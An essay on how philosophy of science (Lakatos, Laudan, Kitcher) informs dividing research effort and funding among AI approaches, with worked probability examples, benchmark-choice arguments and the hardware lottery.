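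Lakatos said his method was for appraising research programmes, not for telling scientists or funding agencies what to do. He thought scientists could stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its failures. Feyerabend objected that the method could be used to condemn a programme but never to stop anyone from working on it.

One of Lakatos's cases shows the risk of judging a research programme early. In 1974 his colleague Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that research explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with research explaining them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn documented large rises in scores from one generation to the next, which heredity couldn't explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

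AI has had similar recoveries. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton recalled that most vision researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks before 2012. A funder who dropped every lagging method in 2005 would have dropped convolutional networks, which won seven years later. But people can use the same argument to defend any idea, good or bad. Supporters of hand-written grammar rules can ask for ten more years, and so can supporters of larger models if larger models stop improving.

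Feyerabend is right that we can't learn from history when to give up on an idea, but a funder can set a deadline for its own money. Suppose an agency gives a team $5 million to spend three years building a symbolic memory for language models. It will renew the grant only if the memory raises reasoning scores by as much as doubling the training compute would. If the team misses the target, the agency has a good reason to spend the money elsewhere. It still doesn't know that the idea is wrong, and another agency could reasonably allow six years.

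### Working on an idea without believing it

The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. He argued that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most problems, weighted by importance, but pursue the research tradition that is now solving problems fastest. Suppose one approach to reading medical scans has solved 80 problems in 20 years but only two this year, while a newer one has solved ten, all this year. By Laudan's rule, a hospital should rely on the older approach and a doctoral student should work on the newer one.

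Cabrera argues in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit* that physicists' angry dispute over string theory arose largely because both sides confused deciding whether to believe a theory with deciding whether to work on it. A theory can be worth years of work without being worth believing. A physicist can't rationally believe two theories that contradict each other, but can work on both to find out which is right. People can also work on an idea that is still too vague to be true or false.

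The same confusion affects arguments about AI strategy. Most respondents to the AAAI survey doubted that scaling would produce AGI, but they could spend their careers on scaling without contradicting themselves if they thought it would teach them the most. Likewise, OpenAI's early bet on scaling could make sense even to someone who thought the scaling hypothesis was probably false.

Laudan's rule for pursuit has several weaknesses. There is no agreed way to count problems or weigh their importance. The rule also gives no reason to start on a new idea, which hasn't solved anything yet. It favors approaches that already have many researchers, since 1,000 researchers will usually solve more problems in a year than ten, even if each of the ten achieves more. And if everyone followed the rule, they would all pursue the same approach.

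### A hundred researchers

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) illustrates that last weakness with a story about chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can study it with X-rays or build models and guess. Each chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all choose that method. But only model-building would have worked, so they never find the answer. Although each chemist chose reasonably, the community would have done better if some of them had built models.

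Suppose 100 researchers can work on approach X or approach Y. If n of them work on X and m on Y, the chances of success are

X: 0.6 · (1 − e^(−n/30))

Y: 0.3 · (1 − e^(−m/30))

X can never have more than a 60% chance of success, however many people join, and Y can never have more than 30%. In both cases, early researchers raise the chance the most.

If all 100 work on X, they succeed with a probability of 0.58. If 70 work on X and 30 on Y, X has a chance of 0.54 and Y has a chance of 0.19. Assuming the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

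1 − (1 − 0.54) · (1 − 0.19) = 0.63

Moving 30 people from X to Y lowers X's chance of success by less than 4 percentage points, because X already had plenty of people. In the 46% of cases where X fails, those 30 people have a 19% chance of succeeding with Y, which adds almost 9 points to the chance that at least one approach succeeds. The field's overall chance of success therefore rises by about 5 points when nearly a third of its researchers work on an approach that everyone agrees is worse.

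Nobody knows these probabilities, but rough estimates are enough to choose a good split. Any division between 60/40 and 80/20 gives at least 0.62. Splitting also limits the damage from a mistake. If everyone has the two approaches reversed, and Y is the one with the 60% ceiling, putting all 100 people on X gives only 0.29, while the 70/30 split gives 0.55.

The assumption of independence matters more. Kitcher assumed that the two methods could never both succeed, which makes splitting more attractive and moves the best division to about 60/40. If Y could instead succeed only when X does, the 70/30 split would give 0.54, which is worse than putting everyone on X. Two neural networks that need the same scarce data may fail together. A neural network and a system of hand-written rules are more likely to fail for different reasons, so a field that wants to hedge should choose approaches that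 differ in what could go wrong.

Kitcher also explains why anyone would work on Y. Suppose success with either approach earns a prize, which goes at random to one of the people who worked on that approach. With all 100 researchers on X, each has a 0.6% chance of winning. The first to switch to Y has a chance of about 1%, so an ambitious researcher will switch. Others follow until about 22 people are working on Y, which gives the field a success probability of 0.62. Selfish researchers can therefore do better for the field than researchers who all choose the most promising method.

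Kitcher thinks stubbornness and loyalty can help in the same way. The confidence of Sutton, LeCun and Amodei in their own approaches may be useful to the field even if two of them are wrong. But ambition won't always produce a good division of effort. Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that a good division also depends on institutions, such as those that choose which projects to fund.

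### When to concentrate

The case for splitting effort depends on the first researchers to join an approach adding the most. Some approaches, however, achieve little until they have enough people or equipment. In Kitcher's model of this, a share x of the required workforce gives 3x² − 2x³ of the full chance of success. A tenth of the workforce gives less than 3%, while half gives 50%. The table compares this case with the original example and with an approach that has a strict threshold.

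| How success depends on effort | 100 on X | 80 on X, 20 on Y | 70 on X, 30 on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early researchers add the most, as in the example | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Both approaches start slowly and need all 100 people for their full chance | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| X has a 0.6 chance with at least 80 people and none with fewer, and Y is as in the example | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.19 |

In the second row, the field should put everyone on X. In the third, it should give X the 80 people it needs and put the other 20 on Y, because they would add nothing to X.

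Compute can have thresholds like these. Reinforcement learning, for example, teaches a model almost nothing until earlier training has made it good enough to succeed occasionally. If that takes a $100 million training run, ten laboratories with $10 million each will all fail, while one with $100 million might succeed. Funders should still ask for evidence of a threshold, because anyone who wants the whole budget has a reason to say that half of it would be useless. Error usually falls smoothly as compute grows, so supporters of a large project can often show some progress at a smaller scale first.

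A laboratory also doesn't have to divide its work in the same proportions as the field. If seven laboratories work only on scaling and three work only on built-in structure, each can pass its threshold and the field still pursues both approaches. Kitcher suggests that when one approach is crowded, a laboratory head can move a whole group to the other and give it the researchers it needs, which a single researcher couldn't do.

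### Choosing what to measure

So far, success has meant solving a known problem. In machine learning, people also have to decide what counts as success. Dotan and Milli argue that this decision depends partly on political and social values.

If one model is more accurate with 1,000 examples and another is more accurate with a million, the organisers of a contest decide which one wins when they choose the size of the data set. In 2010 the ImageNet contest had about 1.46 million pictures in 1,000 categories, while PASCAL VOC, the better-established contest, had 19,737 pictures in 20 categories. Dotan and Milli note that Jürgen Schmidhuber's team had won four vision contests with neural networks in the 16 months before the 2012 ImageNet result, with much less effect on the field. They conclude that ImageNet changed which models researchers preferred and the conditions under which they tested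 them. Since then, researchers have mostly compared models when data and compute are plentiful, which is when neural networks do best.

A contest that counts only accuracy ignores how much data and compute each model uses. Dotan and Milli argue that this favours large companies, increases energy use and encourages firms to collect personal information. Such a contest also gives a model no credit for being easy to inspect, as a decision tree is when it shows a bank why it refused a loan. Someone who cares about these things might prefer to measure accuracy relative to the amount of computation used, as the Allen Institute for AI has proposed under the name "Green AI".

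How good a program looks on the ARC tests can depend heavily on the measure. Case and Danger's small program scored far below the leaders, but it looks excellent for attempting a million puzzles on a $35 budget.

Some comparisons remain objective despite this argument. For privacy reasons, a hospital may want the most accurate system it can train on 5,000 of its own scans. Its values determine the test, but which system is most accurate is a matter of fact. Researchers with different values can accept the same measurements and still recommend different strategies.

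### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Training a neural network takes a huge number of multiplications, many of which a machine can do at the same time. But for decades most computers ran instructions largely one at a time, and popular AI languages such as LISP and Prolog suited symbolic methods. Neural networks became practical at large scale only when researchers began to use graphics chips, developed for other purposes.

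By the same reasoning, neural networks may now be holding back other ideas. Manufacturers design AI chips around the calculations that commercial neural networks need, as the blog Computer Architecture Today explains. Hooker's example is the capsule network, which builds in some knowledge of how an object's parts fit together and runs poorly on these chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds the example of text diffusion, in which a model repeatedly refines a whole passage instead of writing it one token at a time. But it also points out that progress is faster when many people work on methods that existing chips run well.

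Leaving the main path of research is expensive. Hooker puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30–80 million, and few companies will pay that for an unproven method. Without the chip, though, researchers may be unable to show that the method works. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) suggests addressing this by writing algorithms for chips that manufacturers are still planning. Researchers would then be ready when the chips arrive, and their work would give manufacturers a reason to build them.

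Hooker concedes that it is hard to work out what would have happened with different hardware. Comparing methods per operation as well as per hour, as in the experiments on symmetry, shows part of the hardware's effect. The hourly comparison matters more to a laboratory that rents today's chips, while a chip designer has more use for the comparison per operation, because it shows how a method might perform on a machine designed for it.

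The hardware lottery is consistent with Sutton's forecast, since methods that suit existing chips may keep outperforming their rivals. But it offers a different explanation for their past success. If engineers had spent 20 years improving chips for symbolic search, the rivals might have outperformed them in some cases.

### How money shapes the record

Funding has a similar effect on the evidence. Suppose funders pay for 90 projects on a popular strategy and ten on a neglected one, and every project has a 10% chance of success, whichever strategy it follows. On average, the popular strategy will produce nine successes and the neglected one will produce one. If funders take this as a sign that the popular strategy is better and divide next year's money the same way, they will probably see much the same result again. The neglected strategy also has a 35% chance of producing no successes, and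 it might then lose all its funding.

Comparing success rates instead of totals helps, but ten projects are too few to give a reliable rate. Even if the neglected strategy were twice as good, and each project had a 20% chance of success, there would be a 38% chance of seeing at most one success in ten. Rates can also mislead because the popular strategy may attract the best students and have better software, while the neglected one may still have its easiest problems left to solve.

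Dotan and Milli describe this kind of feedback in deep learning. As neural networks became popular, Google and Facebook wrote free software that made them easier to build, and manufacturers designed chips for them. Each improvement made the next success more likely. They also quote a warning about a "rich get richer" cycle, in which groups that already have money and results receive more of both. General methods have had many successes since 2012, but they also received most of the investment, so those successes are weaker evidence than they look.

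Funding also follows results. Neural networks were unpopular in computer vision before their ImageNet victory in 2012, and most of the special software and chips came afterward. Investors saw the method beat its better-established rivals by a wide margin and paid for more of it. Money alone can't explain the rise of neural networks or the decline of symbolic AI, which lost its lead despite having had much of the money and prestige in earlier decades.

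This reply is strong for the 2012 breakthrough but weaker for what followed. Once a method has most of the money, its later successes reflect both its merits and its budget, and the record doesn't show how much each contributed. The most informative results come from methods that won with less money than their rivals, or from experiments in which both sides had the same resources.

Funders can also get better evidence by paying for more projects. Suppose each project on the neglected strategy really had a 20% chance of success. Funding 40 projects instead of ten would reduce the probability of seeing a success rate of 10% or less from 38% to 8%. The 30 extra projects might produce something useful, and they would also make funders much less likely to abandon the better strategy by mistake.
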